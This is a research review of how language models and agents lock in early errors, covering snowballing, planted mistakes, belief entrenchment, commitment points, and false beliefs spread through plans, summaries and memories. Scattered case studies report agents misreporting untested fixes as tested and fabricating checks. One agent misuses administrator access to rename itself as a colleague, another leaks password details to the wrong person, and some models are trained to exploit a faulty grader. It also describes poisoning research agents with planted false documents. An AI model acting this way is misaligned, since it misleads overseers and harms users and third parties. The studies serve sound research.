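The relative risk rises with model size, and Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models snowball faster. But the 8-billion-parameter model made fewer false claims than the smaller ones in both columns. From 1.7 billion parameters upwards, the gap between the columns stays at about 20 percentage points, and the relative risk keeps rising only because the rates in the first column keep falling. The control for difficulty is also rough, because an answer with one false claim in ten and an answer with nine in ten both count as mixed. Some of the clustering may therefore still come from the topic.

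To explain the clustering, Chakrabarti compares each model M with a stronger model O, mostly a larger one from the same family. For a possible next token x, their disagreement is

δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x)

Averaging over the tokens that M might write, weighted by M's own probabilities, the squared disagreement splits into two parts:

E[δ²] = (E[δ])² + Var[δ]

The first part is the squared *bias*, where the bias is the average disagreement (known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The second is the variance, which Chakrabarti calls *risk*. Suppose M gives 90% to the right birth year and 10% to a wrong one, while O gives them 99.9% and 0.1%. With natural logarithms, δ is −0.10 for the right year and 4.61 for the wrong one. The squared disagreement averages 2.13, of which 0.13 is squared bias and 2.00 is variance. Most of the variance comes from the one time in ten that M writes the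 wrong year, which has almost no probability under O. The size of the disagreement about that year can't be calculated from M's probabilities alone.

The squared bias and the variance both shrank as models grew, but the squared bias shrank faster. The variance's share of the squared disagreement therefore rose from 31% at 1.7 billion parameters to 49% at 14 billion.

If M draws the wrong year, that year stays in the text. M's uncertainty about its next token, measured as entropy, jumps at the start of a false claim but loses half of that jump in less than one token. Entropy falls because it depends on how predictable the next token is given the text so far, whether or not that text is true. Once a model has written that a chemist was born in Vienna, "Austria" is easy to predict, even if the chemist was born in Oslo. The spread of the disagreement with O (the square root of the variance) took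 3.4 to 4.6 tokens to lose half of its jump. That is several times longer but still only a few words, so the difference in timing can't by itself explain an error that shapes a whole answer.

Errors that follow other errors are harder to catch with detectors that rely on the model's own uncertainty. One such detector, *semantic entropy*, samples several answers from a model and measures how much they differ in meaning. It was about 30% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in an answer, and these later claims were nearly four times as common.

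Chakrabarti also tried to test the cause by altering the sampling rule at risky points, which cut the variance and left the average disagreement unchanged. Across six models, the rate of false claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74%. But the altered rule makes tokens less likely when O and M assign them very different probabilities, so it brings in some information from O. Part of the improvement may come from better facts rather than from breaking a chain of errors.

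### Pigeonholing, and training against it

Planted errors also affect more capable models on more realistic problems. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They wrote some conversations in which the assistant had already given a wrong answer one or more times and the user asked again without objecting, and others in which the user suggested the wrong answer. They call the effect *pigeonholing* because the context confines the model to a narrow set of answers.

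After five planted mistakes, the three commercial models' accuracy on coding problems fell by an average of 36%. On problems about geometric shapes, accuracy fell by 37% when the earlier error appeared to be the assistant's own, and by slightly more when the user had suggested the error.

In tests of seven smaller models, the researchers chose the planted answers at random from the wrong options of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Each question had three wrong options, so about a third of the models' wrong answers should have matched the planted one by chance. The share that matched was 45% to 87% after two planted mistakes and 75% to 99% after ten. The models' answers also became more uniform. After ten repetitions, Gemma 2 9B gave the same answer to a question in all 50 attempts.

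Ten identical exchanges in a row form an obvious pattern that few real conversations contain. The results for a single planted mistake are more informative. In those tests, the accuracy of three small models fell by 10% to 42%.

Nam and colleagues then trained small models to resist the effect. They planted wrong answers in the training conversations and used reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct final answer. In conversations with planted errors, these models were on average 43% more accurate than models given ordinary reinforcement learning when the errors appeared to be the model's own, and 60% more accurate when the errors came from the user.

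Individual results varied widely around the averages. Qwen3-4B gained nothing on the logical reasoning tests. Part of Qwen2.5-3B's apparent gain comes from comparing it with a model that ordinary reinforcement learning had made worse. When the user made a wrong suggestion, its accuracy on school science questions was 72% before training, 92% after training with errors, and 14% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The training also didn't reliably help models correct themselves over several attempts. Nam and colleagues point out that a model that fails to do so may also be unable to solve the problem, which exposure to planted errors doesn't change.

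### Why reasoning agents still lock in

Zhao and colleagues observed lock-in in agents running on thinking models such as GPT-5, which seems to conflict with the idea that thinking removes self-conditioning. Much of the conflict comes from the scoring of the running sum, which counted a correct addition to a wrong total as correct. By that standard, the git agent did very well after its early mistakes, because it kept writing good pages in the wrong folder. A model could be free of self-conditioning and still lock in, because self-conditioning concerns fresh errors, while lock-in requires only one old error that the agent never goes back to.

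The running-sum task also makes earlier errors easy to ignore. All the words and their numbers stay in the context, so a model can work out the true total from scratch, and the wrong answers are bare numbers with no argument behind them. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested reasoning models with errors that are harder to dismiss. They put another model's incorrect solution into the context, told the model being tested to check it, and then asked for a new solution. On ten hard competition problems, with 16 attempts at each, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 65% to 41%, even though thinking had removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 family. GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52% to 18%. GPT-5 stayed within a point of its original 89%, but it lost about 6 points on a similar set from the following year.

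Models that had seen a wrong solution carried over part of its approach into their own attempts. Cheng and colleagues showed this with a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. They could measure how similar two attempted solutions were by counting the changes needed to turn one into the other. The models' attempts were more similar to the wrong solution when they had seen it than when they hadn't, even if they were warned that it was wrong.

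A model's thinking is also text generated token by token, so an error there can become a premise for later steps. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that errors in a small reasoning model often appeared early in the working and grew through steps that were each locally coherent. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) describes restarting Qwen3-4B's failed working from ten evenly spaced points, with 16 continuations from each. In the examples shown, the model often reached the right answer from the early points, but its success rate then dropped sharply and stayed low. In the running-sum test, the thinking models avoided this problem between turns because the software deleted their old working, but they had no such protection within a turn. Training may reduce the problem here as well. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix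 Conditioning* (2026) reports that models trained to continue from the openings of failed solutions recovered better from misleading early steps.

Self-conditioning may still contribute to real agent failures. Sinha and colleagues reviewed other researchers' annotations of failed runs and estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures on three agent benchmarks resembled self-conditioning, though their criteria also included inefficient plans and misjudged progress.

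An agent's error can also remain in the system after the text containing it is gone. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) used 319 unfinished runs in which an agent had already saved a wrong value. One version of the test corrected the value in the history but left the wrong one in the system, which hurt performance. The git run would have had the same problem. Rewriting step 2 to show a successful change of directory would have left every page in /app, and the agent would have had even less reason to check which folder it was in.

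## How an early answer resists later evidence

An agent that has adopted a wrong answer can still catch the mistake if it uses its later reasoning to test the answer rather than defend it. A reviewer can rarely tell from a single run which the agent did, because an early answer that the agent still holds ten steps later may be right.

### How a rational belief changes

Suppose an editor gives a paper a 60% chance of acceptance and is about to read one more review. Such reviews are favourable for two thirds of accepted papers and a quarter of rejected ones. The chance of a favourable review is 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.5. By Bayes' rule, a favourable review raises the chance of acceptance to 0.4 / 0.5 = 80%, and an unfavourable one lowers it to 40%. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the editor's expected estimate after reading the review is 60%, the same as before.

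This holds for any rational reasoner and any evidence. If b_prior is the belief before the evidence and Δb is the change, then

E[Δb | b_prior = p] = 0 for every p

Under the *martingale property*, a rational editor's expected confidence after a review equals their confidence before it. An editor who expected to be more confident after the review would already have a reason to be more confident now. Beliefs can still change a lot, but nobody can predict the direction from the starting belief alone.

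He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, use the property to detect *belief entrenchment*, a systematic tendency for further reasoning to move a belief in the direction it already leaned. They collect many pairs of earlier and later beliefs and fit a straight line:

Δb = β₀ + β₁ · b_prior + ε

The *Martingale Score* is the estimated slope β₁. A rational reasoner should score about zero. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise more than low ones, and a negative score means the reverse. Four invented beliefs show the calculation:

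| Before | After | Change | Distance of "before" from its mean (0.5) | Change × distance | Distance squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.12 | −0.08 | −0.3 | 0.024 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | −0.04 | −0.1 | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | +0.04 | +0.1 | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 0.88 | +0.08 | +0.3 | 0.024 | 0.09 |
| Sum | | 0 | 0 | 0.056 | 0.20 |

The average change is zero, so the slope is 0.056 / 0.20 = 0.28. Every belief moved further towards the side it was already on.

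### What He and colleagues found

He et al. tested six models, all now old, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The questions came from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket, the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView (where people post opinions and invite counterarguments), and paper acceptance decisions at a machine learning conference. Each model either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself. GPT-4o then read the text and assigned a belief between 0 and 1 after every step.

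With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. They averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for the Reddit opinions. These are slopes for a single step, and the effect can build up over several steps. If a slope of 0.103 held for five steps and a belief of 0.5 did not change, a belief of 0.60 would drift to about 0.66.

Telling the models to consider that they might be wrong barely changed the average score, which was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 without it. Debate helped more, at least on forecasting questions, where 12 of the 18 debate scores were slightly negative and none differed reliably from zero.

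In forecasting, greater entrenchment was associated with lower accuracy. He et al. measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In their fitted line for step-by-step forecasting, the Brier score was slightly below 0.25 at a Martingale Score of zero and above 0.25 at a Martingale Score of 0.04. They did not establish the same link for paper decisions, which they attribute to noise in those decisions.

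### What else could produce a positive score

A model can get a positive score without defending its first answer. The martingale property describes what the reasoner should expect, but the regression uses what actually happened. The two match only if the starting beliefs are well calibrated, meaning that claims given an 80% probability turn out true 80% of the time.

Suppose instead that the claims given 0.8 in the table are true 88% of the time. The first statement was then underconfident, and moving to 0.88 corrected it, improving the expected Brier score from 0.112 to 0.106. If the claims are true only 80% of the time, the same move worsens the expected Brier score from 0.160 to 0.166. The Martingale Score is 0.28 in both cases. An overconfident first statement lowers the Martingale Score and could hide real entrenchment.

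Higher scores went with worse forecasts. This is some evidence that the models weren't merely correcting underconfidence, which should have made their forecasts better. But this link comes from comparing whole setups (one model with one prompt and one way of reasoning), and some of the prompts forbade any mention of the opposing view. The link remained after He et al. controlled for the choice of prompt. They also found that the reasoning moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth on average, so entrenched reasoning wasn't useless.

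Another problem is that the instructions asked GPT-4o for its own belief as an independent observer, not what it thought the reasoning model believed. The score therefore measures how the text sways a reader. A model that was certain throughout but presented its case gradually would still get a positive score. He and colleagues checked GPT-4o's ratings against those of two people and three other models and found correlations between 0.72 and 0.88. That is good agreement about the level of belief, but the score depends on small changes from one step to the next. Random noise in the ratings can't explain the positive scores, though, because when a judge rates a starting belief too high by chance, the next rating tends to be lower, which pushes the slope down.

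One result is hard to reconcile with what the score is meant to measure. A third prompt, which told the models to argue only for their existing belief, should have produced the most entrenchment. But all three negative scores for step-by-step reasoning came from this prompt, in the paper decisions.

The models also received no new information while they reasoned, so the study tests whether reasoning alone strengthens a model's existing view. This differs somewhat from testing whether a model ignores contrary evidence.

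### Changing the first step

*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests this more directly, by altering a reasoning model's early answer to competition mathematics problems and observing what follows. It counts everything the model writes before its first "Alternatively" as the first step, because that word often marks a switch to another approach.

Liao and colleagues began by cutting the model's reasoning off after the first step and making it answer. When this early answer was wrong, accuracy after full reasoning was 40% lower on average than when the early answer was right. To check whether difficulty alone explained the gap, they sorted the questions by how often the model solved them. The gap was still 43% for the hardest group and 33% for the easiest.

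Next they replaced the model's first step with its own correct final write-up, minus the sentences that announced the answer. In a second version they also changed the answer in the remaining working by 1 or 10. For example, one write-up correctly found m = 100 and n = 13 but now gave m + n as 103 instead of 113. The model then had to continue from the word "Alternatively", which is practically a cue to reconsider.

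A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reached the right answer 94.8% of the time after the correct version and 28.5% after the altered one. For Qwen3-8B the figures were 71.4% and 37.0%. Qwen3-8B wrote about 8,000 further tokens in both cases, more than enough to redo one addition.

These drops overstate the harm done by a bad start, because the correct version nearly gives away the answer. Liao and colleagues made a fairer comparison, with models given only the question. Their benchmark has 53 questions, each paired with a faulty first step from which two small models had failed to recover. Most of the eight models they tested scored between 3.7 and 11.4 percentage points lower with the faulty step, a difference of about two to six questions. The largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, scored no lower.

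The faulty steps in the benchmark were the beginnings of attempts that a model had abandoned for another approach, while the altered write-ups were complete arguments with a definite result. A complete argument may be harder to reconsider than an abandoned beginning. But the two tests also used different questions and mostly different models, so this explanation is only a guess.

### When the answer becomes fixed

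To find when a model settles on its own answer, researchers can stop its reasoning after each sentence, add a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and record the answer and its probability. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) did this with three open-weight models in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the *commitment boundary*. In one model's runs, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Gemma 4 reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

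The text after the boundary often included hedges and rechecks, but it hardly affected the answer. When the researchers altered 20% of the numbers in that text, gpt-oss-20b kept its answer 95% of the time. When they instead altered numbers in the text up to the boundary and cut off the rest, it kept its answer only 61% of the time. A recheck in the written reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the model might still have changed its answer.

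Before the boundary, many runs passed through one or more confident guesses that the model later dropped. These runs were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer. However, forcing an answer shows only what the model would answer if it had to stop, and it might have revised that answer if it had continued.

Researchers can also train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the final answer from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared a probe, forced answers and a second language model that read only the reasoning. On easy questions that mostly required recall, the probe could often predict the final answer almost from the start, long before the second model could. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually,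 which suggests that the models were working out the answer as they wrote.

Backtracking was also more meaningful than the results from Scalena and colleagues might suggest. In DeepSeek-R1's answers to the easier questions, Boppana and colleagues found backtracking, sudden realisations or reconsiderations in 2.0% of steps when the probe was confident throughout, and in 4.5% otherwise. These moments were therefore more common with real uncertainty, though they also occurred without it. A model can abandon even a confident early answer if it comes across a specific reason to doubt it. In one run, the probe's confidence in a wrong answer about Python rose to 90%. At step 38, the model noticed that the question concerned Python 3, not Python 2, and both the text and the probe switched to the right answer.

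Some decisions can be detected before the model writes any reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether a model would call an external tool, a choice that agents make constantly. A probe could predict the decision from the model's activations before the reasoning was under way, in some cases before its first token. The researchers then pushed the activations towards the opposite decision, a technique called *steering*. This reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark, and the written reasoning often justified the new decision. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which steering pushed models towards wrong answers. Some of their explanations relied on invented facts, and others used true facts that didn't support the conclusion.

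### When the fixed answer is wrong

Committing early to a correct answer is harmless and can save computation. Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 once the probe's confidence reached 95%, which saved 68% of the tokens on the easier questions and kept 97% of the accuracy. Early commitment is dangerous when the answer is wrong, and many of these studies can't measure how often that happens.

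Scalena and colleagues kept only runs in which the model was wrong without reasoning and reasoning greatly raised its confidence in the correct answer. This excludes runs in which reasoning led the model to a wrong answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that nine models' internal commitment matched what they had written on only 61.9% of steps. But it measured commitment by the probability of the correct answer, so a model that had settled firmly on a wrong answer would look undecided.

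Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, avoid this problem by tracking whatever answer the model eventually gives. For a yes/no question, they calculate

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

from the model's own probabilities at each token. They count the model as committed from the first point at which δ favours its eventual answer by at least 2 (a probability of about 88%) and never switches sides again before the answer appears. In simple arithmetic tasks, Qwen3-4B committed an average of 17 to 31 tokens before it stated its verdict. In the one task where it made mistakes, it committed early to the wrong answer in eight of its ten wrong runs. The average lead in those eight was about 19 tokens, compared with 31 for the task overall. Early commitment was therefore no sign of a correct answer, although eight runs are too few to say whether wrong answers generally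 settle later.

Pan, Xu and Shen (2026), in *The Image Still Has a Say*, gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images, multiple-choice questions about pictures. In 33.8% of its errors, the wrong option had taken the lead by the halfway point of the reasoning and never lost it. The study looked only at wrong answers, so it doesn't show that early commitment makes errors more likely.

Their data also suggests that the reasoning created some of the errors. Across the wrong answers, the correct option was on average slightly ahead before any reasoning (0.285 to 0.268), but the wrong option led after the first quarter of the reasoning (0.285 to 0.266) and stayed ahead.

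The model had access to the picture throughout, so this is one of the few tests in which evidence against the chosen answer stayed available. Pan and colleagues replaced the picture with a blank, blurred or unrelated one and measured how the probabilities changed. By the end of the reasoning, the real picture supported the correct option more strongly than the wrong one, yet the model still chose the wrong one. They then shifted some of the model's attention from the text to relevant parts of the picture, but only while it wrote the final answer. This corrected 7% to 18% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's wrong answers, depending on the benchmark, and made 1% to 3% of its right answers wrong. In the cases this corrected, the model had originally given the picture too little weight.

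Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, studied how Qwen3-8B answers a user who wants to wash a car and asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The correct answer is to drive, because the car must be there. In 210 attempts, the model recommended walking 194 times, driving 10 times and neither 6 times. Thinking mode barely helped, although it produced nine of the ten correct answers. In one attempt, the model raised the possibility that the car was already near the car wash, then dropped it and recommended walking.

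Jo also used a second model to interpret Qwen3-8B's activations just before Qwen3-8B made its recommendation. Jo examined six attempts that ended in "drive", and in five of them the second model still interpreted the activations as "walk". This is consistent with Qwen3-8B leaning towards walking and occasionally correcting itself late. But the evidence is preliminary. It comes from a few attempts at one question, and the second model's accuracy depended heavily on how Jo phrased the query.

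Early confidence may be more useful as a warning when researchers know what an honest derivation looks like. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models with a faulty grader that accepted any mathematical answer divisible by 5. Confidence tended to be high early when a model exploited this flaw with an answer that a sound grader would have rejected, and rose more gradually when the model derived its answer properly. The researchers deliberately taught the models this shortcut, so the contrast may be weaker for honest mistakes.

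### When a first impression prolongs deliberation

A model can keep reasoning at length after forming a first impression. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) made reasoning models answer immediately, 64 times per question, and compared these guesses with the answer each model gave after reasoning. Within each task, the reasoning was 21% to 43% longer on questions where the guesses were further from the final answer than on those where they were closer. The models often reached an answer early and then kept rechecking it.

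Dang and colleagues attribute the extra length to the conflict rather than to harder questions, which could produce both bad guesses and long reasoning. They base this on the finding that the models needed about the same amount of text to reach their first answer whether or not the guess was far off. They also deleted the question from the context as soon as a model had reached its first answer, which cut the remaining reasoning by 31% to 53% and left accuracy about the same. But removing the question also leaves the model less to recheck, so this test alone doesn't isolate the effect of the first impression. In a more specific test, training a model to make wrong first guesses lengthened its deliberation, and training it to make accurate ones shortened it.

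On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the three models' first guesses were right at most 3.3% of the time, but their answers after reasoning were right 63% to 77% of the time. Almost every correct answer therefore replaced a wrong first guess, whereas Qwen3-8B hardly ever changed its wrong answer about the car wash. The difference probably arises because solving a mathematics problem requires calculating a result that can contradict the guess. A model can consider distance, weather and effort at length without finding anything that contradicts "walk". The git agent was in a similar position between steps 7 and 22, because nothing in the pages it wrote could show that it was in the wrong folder.

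## How plans, notes and messages carry a false belief forward

A step in an agent's run can leave behind records that outlast it. The agent may write a plan or a *fact sheet* (a list of what it takes to be established), save a note for future tasks, message another agent, or change a file. When the context grows too long, the software may also replace most of it with a summary. Later steps often depend on these records instead of the original evidence, and the records tend to leave out where a claim came from and how certain it was. In the git run, for example, the finished pages didn't show that the agent had only assumed it was in the right folder.

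### Errors that start in a plan

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced this process in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In these systems, several language models with different roles share a task. For each run, they recorded the earliest error whose consequences reached the final failure, how that error spread, and any evidence against it. Eighty-eight of the runs came from Who&When, the collection Zhang, Yin and colleagues published with their test for decisive errors.

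In the Who&When runs, the median error occurred 18% of the way through. In 71 of the 95 runs, the error first affected the agents' own picture of the task, such as a plan, a fact sheet or a belief about what a web page showed. The most common kind of error was a bad decision made with adequate information (42%), followed by fabrication (26%), in which an agent claimed a fact or search result it had never obtained, or a check it had never carried out. In ten runs, the managing agent gave its team a garbled version of the task or a different one, so the agents that answered never saw the real question.

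In 37 of the 88 Who&When runs, the origin came before the decisive error that human annotators had marked. Usually the plan or fact sheet already contained the wrong assumption, and an agent acted on it at the marked step.

False beliefs commonly passed from one agent's notes into a message to another agent, which then acted on them. In a published run of a system called HyperAgent, one agent planned a repair to a slider in a plotting library, and others edited and ran the code. The testing agent ran a script that opened a window and waited for a person to try the slider. The terminal printed only a message about fonts, but the testing agent reported that the problem was resolved, adding at the end that its output was "just an example". The planning agent then declared the solution tested and ended the task.

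### Contradicting evidence that no agent used

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), no agent acted on it. In 41 of these 60 runs, no agent mentioned the evidence, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. In one case, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

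These figures don't show how often agents ignore evidence in general, because the sample excludes runs in which an agent noticed the contradiction and recovered. Some agents also had no chance to finish. More than half of the 29 runs from one system, Magentic-One, ended when the model provider's content filter blocked a request and the surrounding software printed a final answer that no agent had written.

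Wang and colleagues also describe a run, not among the 95, in which the evidence stayed visible. The run comes from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates a software company. The agent, running on Amazon's Nova Pro, had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of a code repository, copy the repository and start a server. Instead of looking Alex up, it used its administrator access to the company chat to rename its own account "Alex Turner", so the directory then listed two people with that name. It tried some guessed web addresses and two web searches without success, then opened a conversation with a different colleague, Mike Chen, and wrote a message that began "Hi Alex".

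For the remaining 81 turns, the agent reported that it was waiting for Alex to reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still renamed. The conversation heading showed the real recipient, and the directory showed the duplicate name, but the agent used neither. Each report added another line to the context implying that Alex had received the question.

A message to the wrong person can also do immediate harm. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent in the same simulated company that had to contact several colleagues about their passwords. It tried to switch from Mike Chen's conversation to Mark Johnson's, but the click failed and the screen still showed Mike's. The agent assumed that the switch had worked and sent Mark's details to Mike. The git agent made much the same assumption about its change of directory, but this agent could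 not take its message back.

### Why replanning and restoring often fail

In 29 of the 95 runs, an agent or a tool flagged that something was wrong. Agents responded in 34 runs, usually with a retry or a new plan, but no response fully removed the false belief. This is partly a result of the method. If a response had removed the belief in time, the belief would not have contributed to the final failure, and Wang and colleagues would have recorded a different error.

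When agents replanned, they typically changed their next action but kept the false belief that had caused the trouble, so the same problem came back in another form. An agent bases its new plan on what it believes, including the false belief. For example, the agent that misread "sudo: not found" kept changing folders but never revised its belief about administrator rights. Magentic-One had a mechanism for detecting loops, but a warning that steps are repeating doesn't identify the belief that makes them repeat.

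Another remedy is to restore the agent's own state to a point just before the error. Wang and colleagues judged that this would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so they expected a restored agent to repeat it. In the other four, the error had already spread to the agents' shared state. Restoring an agent also does not undo its changes to outside systems, such as the renamed account. The sample provides little evidence about this problem because almost none of the runs changed a shared or third-party system.

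The figure of 35 may be too low, because a language model doesn't always write the same plan twice, and some of the coding agents that researchers restarted just before a bad step went on to succeed. Wang and colleagues did not rerun any agents, so they could only judge what each remedy would have done. They estimated that a separate model reading the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74% of runs, rechecking beliefs against the environment in 43%, and recording the source of each stored fact in 38%.

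A model also did the annotation. One instance of Claude read each run in full, and the study did not measure how well human annotators would agree with each other using the same instructions. In 59% of the Who&When runs, the origin Claude marked was within one step of the decisive error marked by humans. The two can differ because an origin can come before the decisive error, but Claude's labels are still less certain than the human-checked ones from Zhao and colleagues.

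### How summaries turn plans into facts

*Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives an early account of false notes, from an agent playing the video game Pokémon Blue. Every 100 turns, the software replaced the record of the agent's actions with a summary, and every 1,000 turns it compressed the summaries again. The agent also kept a list of goals. The report uses the term "context poisoning" for false information about the game's state entering these goals and summaries.

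At one point in the game, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, the guard wants an item called Tea, which doesn't exist in the original. The agent confused the versions and spent many hours looking for Tea or trying to give it to the guard. A second instance of Gemini reviewed the agent's play every 25 turns and tried to point out such mistakes, but it saw the same context as the agent, including any false notes.

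When a run approaches the model's limit on input length, many agent systems have a model summarise the older part, a step known as *compaction*. The agent then continues from the original task, the summary and the most recent exchanges. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) collected 29 of the prompts that agent programs use for this. In 21 of them, the summarising model had to supply decisions or next steps as well as a record of events. The resulting summary mixes the model's own reasoning with what the environment returned, and the agent can't tell the two apart.

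They then examined 667 summaries from runs in which GPT-5.6 Luna used simulated phone and web applications. A classifier checked whether each entry had a source in the environment's output or in the previous summary.

| Section of the summary | Entries | Share without a source |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
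| Open to-dos | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending requests from the user | 1,384 | 86.1% |

An entry without a source may still be correct. For example, a to-do that correctly restates the user's instructions would count as unsupported, because the instructions were not among the permitted sources. The classifier was also strict, so in that respect the shares of unsupported entries are upper limits. But an entry that only repeated a guess from the previous summary counted as supported.

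The failed runs show the harm more clearly. After setting aside nine runs of a faulty task, Min and Chen traced 35 failures back to the action that caused them. In 29, the agent was carrying out a specific entry in the summary. No environment output supported 22 of those entries, and 3 contradicted what the environment had returned. In one task, the user wanted to send a friend the movie titles that the friend had asked for. The summarising model shortened this to a to-do item for sending the movie list, and the agent sent every title it had found. The 35 failures came from only ten task scenarios, so they are not 35 independent cases.

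Only about a fifth of the unsupported entries under decisions and to-dos reappeared in the following summary, but the summarising model wrote new ones each time, so their number stayed at about four. Removing a false entry once is not enough. Min and Chen deleted unsupported entries at every compaction without changing the agent or the summarising model. The share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points across four combinations of model and benchmark. This is stronger evidence than the traced failures, because it shows the agents did better without those entries.

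Compaction can also delete correct information that would have prevented an error. In one example from *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026), a summary made at a fixed interval, in the middle of the agent's reasoning, erased four facts the agent had already verified, so the model had to guess. In real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to avoid six times as often as it dropped specifications of what to build, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026). An agent can often recover a lost specification by rereading its files, but an instruction such as "check the folder before writing" may have existed only in the conversation.

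### Memories without a source

Some agents also save facts and lessons for later tasks. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to the source of a claim when a model turns a conversation into memories. They wrote 350 pairs of conversation histories. In one history of each pair, the user made a claim directly, such as that they lived in Seattle. In the other, the same claim came only from a tool, a document or the assistant, and the user never confirmed it. Either history could produce the memory "The user lives in Seattle".

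The researchers combined seven sets of memory-writing instructions with seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the model stored at least some unconfirmed claims with more authority than their source justified. The other combination avoided this only because it stored no unconfirmed claims. On average, the models left out 74.0% of the unconfirmed claims, stored 17.8% with too much authority, and stored 8.2% as unconfirmed. So about two thirds of the unconfirmed claims they stored looked more authoritative than they should have.

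Zhan and colleagues then gave agents memories with the source removed and a task that required the claim. The agents took the action in 50.3% of cases where the user had not authorised it and 49.4% of cases where the user had, so they could not tell the two situations apart. Mentioning the source in the text of the memory reduced unauthorised actions only to 40.5%. Adding a separate label stating the claim's authority reduced them to 2.7%, with authorised actions at 53.9%.

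This experiment concerns permission rather than truth, and an unconfirmed claim may well be correct. But a memory that drops "according to a web page" also loses a reason to doubt the claim. The results suggest that a hedge in ordinary prose may not be enough to make a later agent cautious. It also helped to tell the memory-writing model to preserve who made a claim, how certain it was and whether the user had endorsed it. When the models had to keep the claim, this instruction cut the share of claims stored with too much authority from 55.8% to 9.9%.

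A model can turn an accurate record of experience into bad advice by repeatedly rewriting it. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 19 puzzles, all of which it could solve without memory. Its accuracy fell when it relied on repeatedly rewritten notes, even though the model rewriting them had the correct solutions each time. A correction may not help if the old entry stays in memory, and *HaluMem* (2025) found that updating was a persistent weakness of the memory systems it tested.

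An agent can also follow a bad memory after finding the right answer. In an example from *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), an agent's memory linked the word "Tuesday" to doubling a number. On a new arithmetic problem that mentioned Tuesday, the agent recognised that the answer was 61, then doubled it and answered 122.

### When a late error does more damage

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of timing and found that early errors did less harm than later ones, even though they have more time to spread through plans, summaries and messages. The study looked at deep-research agents, which search the web over many steps and write a long report. For each of 100 research questions, a model wrote convincing documents in support of a false answer. One question was about simulating an electric field around a catalyst. The false documents recommended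 a nonexistent setting in a chemistry program and claimed that 92% of research groups in the field had adopted it.

The researchers ran two open-source systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three models each. No report adopted the false conclusion without the false documents, but 54.7% did when a single one was available. To vary the timing, the researchers added up to three false documents to the results of the first search, made them available to later searches, or added them to the results of the last search before the agent wrote its report.

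| When the false documents entered | DeerFlow | WebThinker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First search | 53.3% | 27.7% | 40.5% |
| Later searches | 49.7% | 38.7% | 44.2% |
| Last search before writing | 83.3% | 87.7% | 85.5% |

The likely reason is that further research can contradict an early document or crowd it out. WebThinker breaks a question into smaller searches and compresses what it finds, which may have removed some of the false claims. Compression can discard errors as well as preserve them. WebThinker no longer had this advantage by the last search.

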